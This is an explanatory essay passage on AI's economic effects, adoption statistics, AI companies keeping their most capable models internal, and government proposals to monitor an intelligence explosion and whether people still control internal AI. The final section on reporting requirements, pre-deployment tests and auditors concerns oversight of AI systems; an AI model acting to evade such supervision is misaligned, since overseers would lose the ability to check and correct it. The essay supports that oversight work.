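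Late-2026 data on AI use fit their view of the economy fairly well. Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup reported in November that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's August survey, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no higher than before.

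Economists' forecasts also separate AI's ability from economic growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists give a 47 per cent chance that the world in 2030 will most resemble a scenario of moderate progress, in which AI runs semi-autonomous laboratories and does coding tasks that would take a person five days. The same study cites a projection from the Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise GDP by just 1.5 per cent by 2035. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, which they note is well beyond mainstream estimates. The gap comes mostly from disagreement about how much work AI will take over and how soon.

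Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests a reply by separating bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. The Census Bureau, Gallup and McKinsey figures cover the use of AI in the wider economy and give little information about how AI companies use it themselves. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

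Strategic power also needs few adopters. A government could put AI into its armed forces while most businesses still used it for drafting emails, especially if the government feared that a rival was doing the same. Slow procurement rules could delay this, as could generals, who have good reasons to distrust software that fails unpredictably. In *AI 2027*, bureaucracy delays the Pentagon's use of AI in 2026, but fear of China later overcomes it. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples are mostly about firms and professions, so they are weaker evidence about how quickly a state would adopt AI if it believed it was in an arms race.

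AI might also help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI that could do a whole job might learn a firm's habits and need little reorganisation. Current AI doesn't do this reliably, as Epoch AI found when it tried to hand over its own work. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a sufficiently strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology. They doubt that it will arrive and spread soon. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the spillover question of whether AI will acquire the missing skills.

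### AI that stays inside the companies

Adoption figures would be even less informative about the most capable AI if companies stopped selling it. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use, out of public view. But of the 20 who clearly addressed what AI companies would do with models able to speed up AI research, only half expected them to keep the models internal. A fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

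The most common reason interviewees gave for keeping a model internal, which came up in 12 interviews, was that selling it would help competitors. In ten interviews, they mentioned a shortage of computing power. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, renting that computing power to customers would be a poor use of it. Interviewees also mentioned the need for revenue and investment, as reasons to sell access, in ten interviews. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of the 25 participants through personal contacts, so the proportions may not hold for AI researchers in general. The interviews also date from August and September 2025, before most of the progress described here.

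If these researchers are right, the economy could look ordinary while a company's internal AI became far more capable. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain releases a weaker version of Agent-3 to the public in July 2027 and Agent-5 only in 2028. Slow adoption by businesses would then not be evidence that strategic risks were low or that AI couldn't do the jobs in question.

But keeping a model internal has a drawback that the scenario largely leaves out. One of the researchers pointed out that AI companies have far less expertise in every field other than AI, so they have strong reasons to trade with the rest of the world. A model that never works in hospitals or law firms also doesn't learn from them. If AI can master other professions only through practice, secrecy would slow its progress from AI research to other work. A company might then have to choose between a secret AI with narrow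 skills and a broadly able one that many outsiders had used.

### What governments could watch

Because companies use their newest AI internally first, Chan and colleagues want governments to collect information before any product appears. They propose that AI companies report on three matters:

- Whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Reports would cover how far computing power, data, slow experiments and hard-to-automate tasks limit progress, and how companies divide their research spending.
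- Whether one has begun. The main signs would be the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of improvement in algorithms.
- Whether people are still in control. Companies would describe how they supervise internal AI, which important research decisions they give it, how they decide to use it more widely, and any incidents.

Governments could also have independent experts test AI before a company uses it internally, or place auditors inside the company, just as they already place inspectors at nuclear plants. Chan and colleagues think these stronger requirements make most sense for companies whose AI is best at AI research. They warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one they favour.

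The proposed reports would help settle how fast the feedback loop runs, but they don't measure how far its gains carry over to other fields. The tests before internal use could measure this. Examiners could give each new model the same set of tasks in AI research, law, medicine, engineering and political strategy, and record how much the company had spent on training data for each field. If research scores rose quickly while scores in the other fields barely moved, an AI that could run an economy would probably be further off. The government would still have to worry about hacking and about whether anyone at the company understood what its AI was doing.
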